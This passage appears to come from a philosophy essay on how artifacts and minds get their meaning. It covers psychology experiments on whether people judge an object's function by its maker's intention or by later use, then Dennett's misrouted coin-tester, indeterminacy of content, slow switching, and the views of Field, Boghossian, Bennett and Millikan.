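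In *Why do People Prefer Historically Intended Functions?*, Chaigneau, Castillo and Martinez (2007) instead asked 48 undergraduates at the University of Tarapacá in Chile about function. In one story, an inventor in an ancient culture makes a sharpened stake inside a metal tube and uses it for tattooing, while an assistant uses it to get the soft centre out of a fruit. The objects were unfamiliar, so nobody could answer from memory. The students rated separately whether each purpose was the object's function, from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes").

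Over 60 percent of the students gave the maker's purpose the higher average rating, about 10 percent had no preference and about 30 percent favoured the other purpose. Most of the average ratings were near the middle of the scale, so the students did not treat the assistant's use as simply wrong. Chaigneau and colleagues think that rating two purposes side by side may have led people to balance their answers. Many of them may also have thought the object had two functions, an answer that a forced choice between a net and a hammock doesn't allow.

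In one experiment in *Creators' intentions bias judgments of function independently from causal inferences* (2008), the creator herself changed her mind about what the object was for, and participants' preference for the original purpose tended to disappear. They may therefore have been deferring to the maker's authority over the object, not to whatever purpose came first. If the American factory announced that its old two-bitsers were now for detecting quarter-balboas, these participants might accept the new purpose. This makes it harder to cite the experiments in support of the view that a machine's meaning is complete when it leaves the factory.

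Other people can also have authority over an artifact's purpose. In *From artifacts to human lives*, Prinzing, Rose and colleagues (2024) found that original design and present practice both affect judgments of purpose, but that their effects depend on who designs and uses the thing. In slides with the same title, Prinzing and Knobe describe a study with 1,200 participants that varied design and use separately. In one story, a surgeon's scalpel with a distinctive shape either was or was not designed for a purpose, and either was or was not used for it. Participants judged statements about the scalpel, for example that its purpose is to slice tissue around arteries.

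### One user or a whole community

Stirring coffee with a fountain pen doesn't turn the pen into a spoon. German, Truxaw and Defeyter (2007), in *The Role of Information About “Convention,” “Design,” and “Goal”*, point out that this might be due to convention rather than the designer's intention. Perhaps one person's odd habit can't change what everyone else agrees pens are for. Testing between the two explanations requires a new use that many people share.

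In *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts*, Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) tested how people judge artifacts put to a new use, using line drawings of four invented objects. In one story, Jack made the object for catching goldfish, but it is equally good for carrying bottles. Some participants heard that Sally uses it for carrying bottles, and others heard that everyone does. Participants judged what the object was "really for" in one experiment, and whether it was "really" a bottle carrier or a fish catcher in the other. Each experiment had 40 undergraduates, with an average age of 22 or 23, and 80 children aged four or six. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured the maker's purpose. Each percentage is converted from the average score out of four for 20 people.

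| Participants | Question | One person has the new use | Everyone has the new use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | What is it for? | 76% | 81% |
| Adults | What is it? | 78% | 75% |
| Six-year-olds | What is it for? | 51% | 43% |
| Six-year-olds | What is it? | 71% | 35% |
| Four-year-olds | What is it for? | 51% | 46% |
| Four-year-olds | What is it? | 78% | 58% |

The adults sided with the maker on both questions, however many people had taken up the new use. The children split almost evenly on what the object was for. When asked what it was, they sided with the maker against a single user but not against everyone, though the six-year-olds' 35 percent was not significantly different from an even split. German and colleagues had expected shared use to matter more for names than for functions, because a name works only if people agree on it, while someone can stir coffee with a pen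 whatever anyone else thinks.

Defeyter and colleagues report that German and Johnson (2002) found a similar result in earlier work with five-year-olds. The children had no preference between the maker's purpose and the owner's when they said what an object was for, but they preferred the maker's name for it. In Kelemen's (1999) experiment, by contrast, four- and five-year-olds thought that an object made to stretch clothes was for stretching clothes, even though its user exercised a bad back with it.

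Barrett and colleagues also told versions of their stories in which a whole community shared the new use. The river carried the string object from a people who fish with such objects to a people who rest in them, and it stayed in the second people's village. The Shuar still chose the original category 70.8 percent of the time, compared with 75.0 percent when only one man put the object to the new use. The students chose it 59.7 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent. Neither drop was statistically significant.

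In other experiments, people have judged what an object is for by how a community uses it rather than by what its maker intended. Siegel and Callanan (2007) described an object that someone had made to trap bugs but that many people now used to collect raindrops. *Teleology beyond explanation*, by Joo, Yousif and Knobe, reports that adults and children as young as five tended to say it was for collecting raindrops. Defeyter and colleagues did not find this in adults, and German and colleagues mention that Kelemen got the opposite result with a similar method.

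Joo and colleagues' first experiment, with 800 adults recruited online, may help to explain the disagreement. In one story, someone made a set of metal tubes as drinking straws, but everyone in the town later agreed that people shouldn't drink with them and that they should all be wind chimes instead. Each participant considered only one purpose. Some rated, from 0 to 7, how far they agreed that the tubes were for that purpose. Others rated whether it explained why the tubes look and feel the way they do.

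| Statement | Original purpose | New purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The object is for this purpose | 3.88 | 4.36 |
| The object is the way it is because of this purpose | 4.92 | 3.09 |

The participants easily accepted both that the tubes have their shape because somebody wanted straws and that they are now for making music. The preference for the new purpose was small, and the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the result is quite different from that of Defeyter and colleagues' experiment, where 81 percent of adult answers favoured the maker, even though everyone had taken up the new use in both experiments.

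Jack's neighbours merely use his fish catcher to carry bottles, while the townspeople decide together what the tubes should be and give up the old use. The town's decision is closer to adoption than to a track record. Joo and colleagues found in a later experiment that present use and collective recognition each influenced what people thought an object was for. The effect of present use gives some support to the view that the unnoticed machine can acquire a new purpose. But the people in these stories know what they are using the object for, whereas nobody has thought about which coins the unnoticed machine accepts.

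### The length of the new use

None of these experiments varied how long the new use had lasted, so they provide no evidence about Dennett's question of how long a track record must be. Barrett and colleagues listed this among the open questions in 2008, asking whether the maker's intention would still matter as much if a long time had passed, or if people had never used the object for its original purpose but habitually used it for the new one. In their story, the man who finds the net uses it for resting from that day on, and no comparison group was told that he did so for only a week.

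The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Different groups could read that the two-bitser had been in Panama for a day, a year or thirty years, and that it had accepted few coins or many. Varying time and use separately would show whether people's judgments depend on one or the other. If the proportion favouring the new purpose rose slowly, that would fit a gradual change, but it might only mean that different people switch at different points. To distinguish these, the experimenters would need to ask the same people about several lengths of time, or let them say they weren't sure.

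### How well the object does each job

In most of these stories the object does both jobs about equally well, as the two-bitser does with its two coins. Chaigneau and colleagues varied how well the object did each job in a second experiment with 128 undergraduates. One object served its maker's purpose well and another purpose badly, while a second object did the reverse. Half the students rated what the objects' functions were, and half rated how efficiently the objects performed them.

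The students noticed the differences in efficiency, but these did not affect their judgments of function. Overall, they preferred the maker's purpose, though when the researchers looked at the two kinds of object separately, the preference was statistically significant only for the one that did its original job badly. This fits the view that a useless watch is still a watch, and counts against the idea that people work out an object's function by asking what would best explain its design.

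Yet Joo and colleagues cite a contrary finding by Rose and Schaffer (2017) that people were more likely to agree that a repurposed artifact was for its new purpose if it had been bad at its original one. Joo and colleagues found that success at a function made a difference but a good fit between the object's structure and the function did not, so these findings don't support a simple rule about physical fitness.

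Failing once is different from being generally bad at a job. Fong, Puebla and Nielsen (2024), in *The role of conventionality and design in children's function judgments*, tested 150 children between about four and eight years old. They described one of an object's two possible functions either as what everybody used it for or as what somebody had made it for. In some versions, a character then failed to use the object for that purpose but succeeded with the other. Children who heard these versions split evenly over which function was the real one. When the story had mentioned neither custom nor design, the same failure made children avoid the function that the character had failed at. So hearing that an object is supposed to do something gave them a reason not to treat its failure as decisive.

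Adults seem to give the maker's intention more weight than custom when they judge an artifact's function. Fong and colleagues describe an experiment by Chaigneau and Puebla (2013) about a mountaineering device with two possible uses, one of which led to an accident. Adults still accepted that use as the device's function if the story presented it as the designed use, but not if it was only the conventional one.

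### From functions to meanings

The questions may create some of the preference they measure. Barrett and colleagues worry that people rarely ask whether something is "an A or a B" after hearing its whole history, and that participants may be guessing what the questioner wants. A forced choice could also make a slight leaning look like a firm belief.

German and colleagues describe a task that avoids such questions. Children aged five to seven had to help a puppet reach a high shelf, which they could do by standing a tower of bricks on a box. Six- and seven-year-olds took longer to think of this if they had first seen the box holding things, but five-year-olds did not. So by about six, seeing an object used in its usual way can make another use harder to think of. But boxes are both designed and commonly used to hold things, so the task can't show whether the design or the common use matters.

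If better methods confirmed that most adults side with the maker, that would be good evidence about what they mean by "function" and by words like "teapot". Dennett holds, as Barrett and colleagues point out, that "the inventor is just another user", and the finding would count against his view as a description of ordinary thinking. Psychologists nevertheless call the preference for the maker's intention "the design stance", a phrase they took from him. Ordinary thinking doesn't always favor the maker, though. Barrett and colleagues mention Paul Bloom's example of a house that becomes a church because of what its later users intend.

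It is disputed whether people's judgments about artifacts bear on what a machine's states mean. One reason to think they do is that the meaning of the coin tester's states comes from people's purposes, so how people decide whose purpose counts is at least relevant. Philosophers also already rely on such judgments when they say that a ghost detector's lamp is intuitively wrong every time it lights up, or that Oscar is intuitively mistaken just after he reaches Twin Earth. These are partly claims about how people would respond, and they can be false. Barrett and colleagues remark that their students are often split over whether the liquid on Twin Earth is water, although Putnam, who devised the example, thought it obviously wasn't.

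However, the machine's state gets its meaning from the purposes of its makers, owners and users, and students in Sheffield who read about the machine are none of these. A survey can report what outsiders think about whose purpose counts, but they might be wrong, just as a majority could be wrong about whether a whale is a fish. A theory of content may also deliberately depart from ordinary usage if that explains error better. *Folk Mereology is Teleological* (2015), which concerns when ordinary people think that several things make up a whole, takes the more cautious position, which also seems reasonable here, that we need to understand the ordinary view before we can consider whether to take it seriously.

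The more serious difficulty is that participants in these experiments judged functions and kinds, not content. The egg timer in the board game suggested that content can change while function stays the same. So even the 81 percent of answers that favoured Jack's purpose don't show whether the same adults would call the first quarter-balboa a mistake.

An experimenter could ask participants directly, but would have to word the question carefully. Participants who said that the machine made no mistake might mean that its state correctly represented a quarter-balboa, or only that nothing went wrong because the owner got paid. Another story could help separate these answers. In it, a U.S. quarter goes into the chosen machine, and the owner, who doesn't normally want such coins, is pleased because a friend collects them. Participants who still called the acceptance a mistake would be judging it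 by what the machine is supposed to detect, not just by whether the owner was happy with the result.

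## Whether there is a fact about when meaning changes

Dennett's question about the track record presupposes that at some point the accepting state stops meaning one thing and starts meaning another. The criteria place this point anywhere from the first coin to never, so there may be no such point. But a question can lack a plain answer for several reasons, and most of them are compatible with there being a fact about what the state means. The misrouted machine is a good test because it involves an accident, then some weeks of useful work that nobody notices, and then a decision.

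### Five reasons for having no plain answer

Lost evidence may explain some of our uncertainty about when meaning changes, but it can't explain all of it. Suppose that adoption is the right criterion, and that the manager of a bar in Panama City decided one morning to keep the misrouted machine because it took the local coin. She told nobody and has since died. Then there was a first quarter-balboa that the machine was right to accept, though nobody can now say which coin it was. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, warns against treating lost evidence as a missing fact: "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." But philosophers still disagree about Dennett's machine even though he has told them everything that ever happened to it.

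The boundary may instead be vague. The manager might make up her mind gradually. In March she is only puzzled by the full cash box. In April she stops asking the shipping company to collect the machine, and by June she would object if anyone took it away. In March she clearly hasn't adopted the machine, but by June she has. As with the argument about one more coin, the lack of a sharp boundary is no reason to doubt the clear cases.

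The word "function" may also have several senses, each giving a different answer about when the meaning changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that saying a computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor might mean that its designer or its user intended this. If we mean what the designer intended, the misrouted machine's state means Q throughout. If we mean what the present user intends, it means QB by June. If we mean the tester's role in earning money, it means QB from the first coin. There may be no further question about which sense is right, just as a tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook, and there is no further question about which it really is. On this view, an acceptance is correct or mistaken only relative to one of these senses, much as Kripke thought that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program.

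In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field suggested that a word can refer partly to one thing and partly to another. Newton used "mass" for what he took to be a single quantity. Relativity distinguishes rest mass, which doesn't depend on how fast a body is moving, from relativistic mass, which does. Field thought nothing in Newton's usage favoured either quantity over the other, so the word partially referred to both. On this view, a sentence of Newton's about mass is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

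We can apply this to the misrouted machine in April, when the manager is halfway to a decision. The result differs from giving the state a content joined by "or":

| Object accepted | State partly means Q and partly QB | State means "U.S. quarter or quarter-balboa here now" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. quarter | neither correct nor mistaken | correct |
| Quarter-balboa | neither correct nor mistaken | correct |
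| Slug of kind K | mistaken | mistaken |

Partial reference explains why accepting a slug is a mistake even while the coins are in dispute. But no coin is both a U.S. quarter and a quarter-balboa, so on this view the machine can't correctly accept anything until the dispute is over. Newton's word avoids this problem because many of his sentences are true of both quantities. Partial reference also doesn't fit the mixed-coin machine, whose owner thinks both coins are plainly fine.

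Finally, the state's meaning may be indeterminate, with no fact that favours either reading. Field's proposal differs because it gives the state a definite, if complicated, relation to both coins, which a good theory ought to describe. If no fact favours either reading, a better theory would have nothing more to describe. This indeterminacy could also last beyond a borderline period. If two readings fit everything the machine does and everything people want from it, both could remain available for as long as the machine exists.

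### Dennett's argument from machines to people

Dennett doesn't greatly mind what we say about a coin tester. He wants to reach a conclusion about human beings, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a state means depends on what it is for.
2. When more than one account of what a thing is for is well supported, no deeper fact makes one of them right.
3. So in those cases no deeper fact makes one account of the meaning right.
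4. Natural selection produced people, so human thoughts also depend for their meaning on what something is for.
5. So what people think can be indeterminate in the same way.

To support the second step, Dennett points out that natural selection has no intentions, so when we try to work out what an organ is for, "there is no text to be interpreted". Even a written plan wouldn't settle the question, because someone would have to interpret it.

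The comparison between people and machines meets more resistance, so Dennett supports it with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. You could put it in a fixed station on a good site, but the station couldn't move if someone decided to build a freeway there. So you build the capsule into a giant robot that can look for energy and get out of danger. Dennett compares the fixed station to a plant and the robot to an animal.

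You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have robots too, and yours must decide when to compete with them for supplies and when to form an alliance. It will set itself new goals, some of which could take a century, and another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you. It can also report on its own internal states, and it has something like opinions about what they mean. If artifacts never have more than derived intentionality, all these apparent plans and opinions get their meaning from your wish to survive.

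Dennett argues that people are in the robot's position. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't think, so natural selection did the designing, and people can ignore the purpose they were designed for, just as the robot might ignore yours. Dennett concludes that if the robot has only derived intentionality, people do too.

Dretske replied that learning would probably give some of the robot's states meaning in their own right within days or years. By the same reasoning, people's states would have meaning in their own right too, but this reply gives up the simple claim that artifacts can only borrow their meaning. And even if Dennett is right about where human meaning comes from, that source might fully determine what human states mean, just as your wish to survive could give some of the robot's states a definite content.

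### The panda's thumb and the word "glug"

Dennett therefore needs cases in which the source leaves something undecided. One is the panda's thumb, which Stephen Jay Gould made famous. Pandas handle bamboo with an enlarged wrist bone that looks like an extra thumb. Gould quotes Darwin's remark that if a man built a machine for some purpose out of old wheels, springs and pulleys, we could say that all its parts were specially contrived for that purpose. By this standard, the bone is now for gripping, whatever it was for originally. Dennett goes further and says that it was no more really a wrist bone than it is a thumb. He thinks we can say at most that we are unlikely to go wrong if we treat it as a thumb.

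The example supports the claim that a function can change, but it is weaker evidence that there is no fact about what the function is. A biologist can truthfully say both that the structure is a wrist bone by descent and that it works as a thumb, because the two statements answer different questions. The same is true of saying that the machine is a two-bitser by manufacture and a quarter-balboa detector by use. Indeterminacy requires two incompatible answers to the same question.

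Dennett's example of the word "glug" is better in this respect. He imagines a tribe who use the word for an invisible, explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes. So far the gas has always been methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call it glug. They are mistaken if the word means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon, which includes both gases. They know no chemistry, and nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours either reading. The laws of nature don't settle the matter either, because methane and gaseous hydrocarbons are presumably both natural kinds.

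Dennett holds that nobody can say what "glug" means in this respect because there is no fact to state. Hilary Putnam and other realists, he says, would hold instead that a further fact settles whether the tribe has made an error, even if no outsider could discover it.

The acetylene resembles the first quarter-balboa, since both are new things that trigger an old response. But nobody designed the word "glug", whereas the factory decided that its machine would detect U.S. quarters. If chemists later teach the tribe to distinguish the gases, the word will come to mean one or the other. On Dennett's view, the word had no definite meaning on this point before the lesson, so it won't have switched from one definite meaning to another. Some of the changes that philosophers try to date may likewise be meanings becoming more precise.

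A convincing example of this sort shows only that some meanings are indeterminate. Millikan complains that Dennett sometimes says there may be no deeper facts about what people believe and sometimes says there are none. The "glug" example supports only the weaker claim, since the tribe's words for "mother" or "fire" could still have definite meanings.

### Jones and the horse lookalikes

Dennett illustrates the opposing intuition with a story. Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Another planet is just like Earth, except that it has schmorses instead of horses. Only trained biologists with special equipment can tell the two animals apart, and the locals call schmorses "horses", so we can't tell from Jones's words what he has in mind. Somebody takes Jones there without his knowledge and shows him a schmorse.

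Jones may still believe, wrongly, that he is seeing a horse, or he may believe for the first time, and rightly, that he is seeing a schmorse, or the journey may have upset his mind so badly that he believes neither. It seems that one of these must be true, however hard it is to find out which. Dennett counts John Searle, Jerry Fodor, Dretske, Tyler Burge and Kripke among the philosophers who accept this. They can agree with him that the choice between Q and QB is only a manner of speaking and still think that Jones's case is different.

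There are several reasons to think so. Jones seems to know what he is thinking without studying the history of his species. Kripke imagines Wittgenstein replying to a sceptic that it is "bizarre" to suppose that we lack direct access to whether we mean plus. Jones also has memories and expectations that the coin tester lacks. If a biologist explained the difference to him, Jones would probably admit that he had mistaken the animal for the kind he used to see at home, which is good evidence that he believed it was a horse. But Dennett can use the same evidence, because it gives an interpreter a reason to prefer one reading without requiring a deeper fact.

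Searle's position also suggests that if a machine's state means something only because someone interprets it, the interpreter's thoughts must already mean something. If those thoughts also needed an interpreter, the explanation would never end. Dennett answers that it ends with natural selection, which gives things purposes without representing anything. This avoids the regress, but a critic can still doubt that a process without thoughts could produce thoughts with definite meanings.

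Dretske is concerned with what meaning explains. A murderer who knows what he is doing acts because of what his thoughts mean, and this seems to require that they mean something definite. Dennett compares him with a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes other eggs out of the nest. The cuckoo doesn't know that this gets rid of rivals, but that is still the purpose of its behaviour. Dennett thinks there are many cases in between, while Dretske wants a sharp distinction. The murderer understands much more than the cuckoo, but it doesn't follow that all his thoughts have completely precise content.

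Burge adds that psychology explains behaviour by attributing beliefs with particular contents, and that these explanations seem to work. He sees no good reason to treat the contents as useful fictions. Together, these arguments make it plausible that Jones has a definite belief on his first day among the schmorses. They are much less helpful if he stays for twenty years, learns to ride schmorses and gradually forgets the horses at home.

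### Slow switching

Burge thinks that what a person's thoughts are about can change after a long enough stay in new surroundings. This view comes from externalism, the theory that the contents of thoughts depend partly on things outside the thinker. Paul Boghossian's 1989 paper *Content and Self-Knowledge* describes the two best-known arguments for externalism. In Putnam's argument, people on Earth have the concept *water* partly because H2O is usually in front of them when they think about water. Their duplicates on Twin Earth, where the liquid that resembles water is XYZ, have a different concept, which Boghossian calls *twater*.

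Burge's argument is about how a community uses a word. A person on Earth has the concept *arthritis* partly because he defers to people who use the word for a certain kind of disease. His duplicate lives among people who apply the same word to all rheumatoid ailments, so the duplicate has the concept *tharthritis*.

The standard example of a change between such concepts is Oscar, who moves to Twin Earth without knowing it. He arrives with the concept *water* and, according to most externalists, eventually acquires the concept *twater* without noticing. Philosophers call this a slow switch. Unlike Dennett, Burge thinks there is a definite fact about what Oscar is thinking, even though Oscar's surroundings help determine it.

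The example therefore separates two claims that Dennett tends to discuss together. One is that thinkers have no special authority about what their thoughts mean. The other is that there may be no fact about what those thoughts mean. An externalist can doubt Oscar's authority and still believe that each of his thoughts has definite content.

### Boghossian's puzzle about self-knowledge

People normally know what they are thinking without inferring it. Boghossian's example is the thought that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias. Anyone who thinks this knows immediately that they have thought it, before the thought could have affected their behaviour. But if the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings, it is unclear how the thinker can know that content without investigating them.

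Boghossian admits that this way of putting the problem is too quick. Someone can know by looking that she has a dime in her hand, though she couldn't distinguish it from every imaginable counterfeit. She only has to be able to rule out the alternatives that are relevant in her situation, and in ordinary life XYZ isn't one of them. Slow switching makes it relevant. Suppose Oscar moves back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth, staying long enough each time for the local concept to replace the previous one. Soon after *water* has replaced *twater*, someone asks him whether he recently had thoughts about any other liquid like water. He says no, but according to the externalist he did.

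Peter Ludlow has set out the resulting argument about memory in steps, which for Oscar are roughly:

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew about his earlier thought when he had it.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He doesn't now know what he was thinking then.
4. So he didn't know it at the time.

Burge answers that when Oscar judges that he is thinking that water is wet, the judgment contains the thought it is about. If moving to Twin Earth changes the thought, it changes the judgment too, so the two always match. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, calls this the inclusion view. Boghossian replies that a judgment that makes itself true isn't genuine knowledge. The second step is also questionable, because Oscar may have lost the concept he needs to remember his earlier thought. Losing a concept could make earlier knowledge unavailable,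 even though it isn't ordinary forgetting. Richardson thinks both the memory argument and the usual replies overlook what scientists have learned about memory.

Boghossian treats the argument that people don't know their own minds as a paradox, in which premises that look acceptable lead to a conclusion that nobody can accept. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification*, he wrote in the introduction to a later collection of his papers that we still have no satisfactory solution. In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Henry Jackman argues that if concepts often switched, people would have trouble knowing even the thoughts whose concepts hadn't switched, because they would have to rule out a switch. He adds that this alone would not be a reason to reject externalism.

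None of this is a problem for the coin tester, which doesn't have to know what its states mean. A philosopher who wants to maintain that people know their own thoughts therefore has a reason to treat Oscar differently from the machine. But the puzzle is about whether Oscar can know which thought he has, so it doesn't show that there is no fact about which thought it is.

### How long a slow switch takes

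Externalists rarely say how long a person must spend in a new environment to acquire the local concepts. Boghossian reports that most of them think it would eventually happen, but he gives no figure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, there is also no agreement about the result. On the usual interpretation, the concept *twater* replaces *water*. But Oscar might keep the old concept and gain the new one, so that "water" means one thing when he talks about his childhood and another when he orders a drink. He might also acquire a concept that covers both liquids, or it might be indeterminate which concept his word expresses. Someone who thinks most thoughts have definite content can therefore accept that there is an indeterminate period.

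The encyclopedia names only two philosophers, Jane Heal and Sanford Goldberg, who have considered at any length how to choose between these interpretations. Heal points out that if we asked Oscar in his first few days what he meant by "water", he would give a mixed list, which might include what he bathed in last week (H2O) and what is in his glass now (XYZ). She says the switch is complete when samples from the new place, which Oscar remembers and can recognise, set the standard for what else counts as water. This criterion specifies what has to change, but not how many days the change takes.

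She also shows how hard it can be to interpret a single sentence. Suppose Oscar, after years on Twin Earth, says he now drinks only water but used to drink water with gin. His first use of "water" seems to be about XYZ, because that is what he drinks now. If he means the same thing both times, the second use is about XYZ too. But we could equally start from the second use, which seems to report a memory of H2O, and conclude that the first is also about H2O. Heal thinks the better interpretation may depend on our purposes, which brings her quite close to Dennett, at least about this sentence.

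Goldberg suggests that we should normally interpret people in relation to their present surroundings. Exceptions include cases where someone has only just arrived, has reasons for a belief that make sense only in relation to the old place, or means to report a particular event that happened there. It also matters whether the person would reject the new interpretation after learning about the switch.

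These guidelines are hard to apply to the two-bitser, which has no reasons or memories and can't reject an interpretation. The rule about present surroundings favours QB, while the exception for recent arrivals favours Q on the first day, but Goldberg doesn't say when an arrival stops being recent. The coin that mechanics use to check the two-bitser might be the closest equivalent to one of Heal's standard-setting samples, but whoever chooses that coin has already decided what the machine should accept.

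### Bennett's objections to the vending machine

Dennett once took the philosopher Jonathan Bennett to believe that the content of mental states can always be highly determinate. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, says this was a misunderstanding. He accepts that there is some indeterminacy and that there could be a great deal, but has no view about how much there is. He also agrees with Dennett that if no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, we shouldn't say that one answer is right but hidden from us.

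Dennett claims that our intentionality is derived and *hence* potentially indeterminate, but Bennett doesn't see what justifies the "hence". It is indeed hard to see why derived meaning should be less definite than any other kind. The meaning of a red traffic light comes entirely from people's purposes, but few drivers find it unclear. And a thought could be vague even if its meaning weren't derived. So the robot story can't establish indeterminacy without the separate claim that no deeper fact decides between well-supported functions.

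Bennett finds three faults with the vending machine as a model for minds:

- Natural selection explains where an animal came from, while the wishes of the machine's present owner have nothing to do with its origin. Evolution can't give an individual animal a new purpose halfway through its life, as the franchise-holder can with the machine.
- The machine's behaviour is too simple. If nothing in it gives us a basis for calling an acceptance an error, we can just say that it makes no errors. We would not have to say the same about animals that behave in more complex ways.
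- The machine does nothing to pursue a goal. It doesn't try to get coins, and if its goal were to get rid of drinks, any coin it accepted would serve. Even a thermostat, which acts to keep a room at a certain temperature, is a better example.

He considers the second fault probably the most serious, and he illustrates it with an animal that catches flies but sometimes snaps at bits of bark in the wind. If this were all it ever did, we could say that it always thinks it is getting something small and dark, and is always right. But suppose it also catches flies in several other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark. Then we have a reason to say that it wants flies and is mistaken about the bark, even if we don't know how it evolved.

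Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that he chose a very simple device, a coin tester, so that everyone could agree that no deep fact settles what counts as an error for it. He challenges his opponents to show which features of more complicated cases, such as Twin Earth, let us appeal to anything other than the surrounding purposes. He also doubts that complexity settles the matter, because one theorist may see the pursuit of food where another sees a collection of separate reflexes.

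Bennett has the stronger argument about the flies, since other behaviour can rule out a reading. But it can't always do so. The tribe's behaviour is much more complex than the animal's, and by hypothesis none of it reveals whether "glug" covers acetylene. Complexity makes definite content more common but doesn't guarantee it. Bennett's method is almost no help with the two-bitser, because the machine never treats the two coins differently.

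### How far Millikan agrees with Dennett

Dennett lists Ruth Millikan among the philosophers on his side, and she shares his premise that meaning depends on function. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* she also accepts that functions can be indeterminate. But she thinks most human thoughts have determinate content, within fairly close limits.

Millikan mainly argues against the idea that indeterminacy spreads. W. V. Quine argued that we could translate a whole language in incompatible ways, making up for a change in one word by changing others. If the meaning of every thought depended on the meanings of the thoughts around it, uncertainty about one could affect them all. Millikan replies that nothing in natural selection resembles a network of beliefs. If it is unclear what the frog's eye is for, that does not make it any less clear what the frog's heart is for. She thinks it is possible but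 unproven that human thoughts depend on one another in the way Quine supposed, and she sees no reason to assume it.

Millikan does recognise several more limited kinds of indeterminacy. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. If selection similarly favoured a sense organ for carrying two slightly different kinds of information, its signals might have equivocal content. There can also be vagueness about how to describe a function. When a frog catches a fly, the signal from its eye could be said to represent a fly, some food or certain protein molecules, and Millikan doubts that there is a principled way to choose.

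Other cases arise when a system works in conditions it wasn't designed for. Someone who looks into a stereoscope seems to see one picture, though each eye is shown a different one, and what she sees is equivocal between the two. A person who has confused identical twins may have one thought that is about both. This is close to Field's description of "mass", but Millikan attributes it to a failure of the ability to keep track of individuals.

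She calls any indeterminacy while one function replaces another "temporary and uninteresting". A trait that has acquired a new use is normally under selection for that use, and its earlier selection for something else doesn't cancel this. During the transition, selection more typically favours the trait for both functions at once.

This is probably the right attitude for a biologist who wants to know what wings are for, but it is less satisfying as an answer to Dennett, because he is asking about the transition. If the two-bitser's meaning is indeterminate for its first three years in Panama, at 393 coins a day, then the status of more than 400,000 acceptances is indeterminate. Saying that the tester has both functions during this time doesn't help, because it leaves open which one fixes the content.

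Millikan and Dennett also seem to disagree about when there is no fact about which of two functions an organ has. Suppose two accounts of an organ's function fit all the evidence biologists will ever find. Millikan can still say that natural selection favoured the organ for only one of the two reasons. She therefore rejects Dennett's second step if it concerns the available evidence. She can accept it if it concerns everything that actually happened, and then they differ mainly about how often the whole history is compatible with both functions.

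Even then, she wants a firmer boundary than Dennett does. In her view, a strong realist about meaning can allow that some states have no content and that others have indeterminate content, but must hold that it is determinate which states are which. This requirement works well for confused twins and stereoscopes, but it is hard to meet when a change comes about one coin at a time. There would have to be a last quarter-balboa that the machine definitely mistakes for a U.S. quarter, followed by a first one whose acceptance is indeterminate, and that boundary is no easier to find than the coin at which Q becomes QB.
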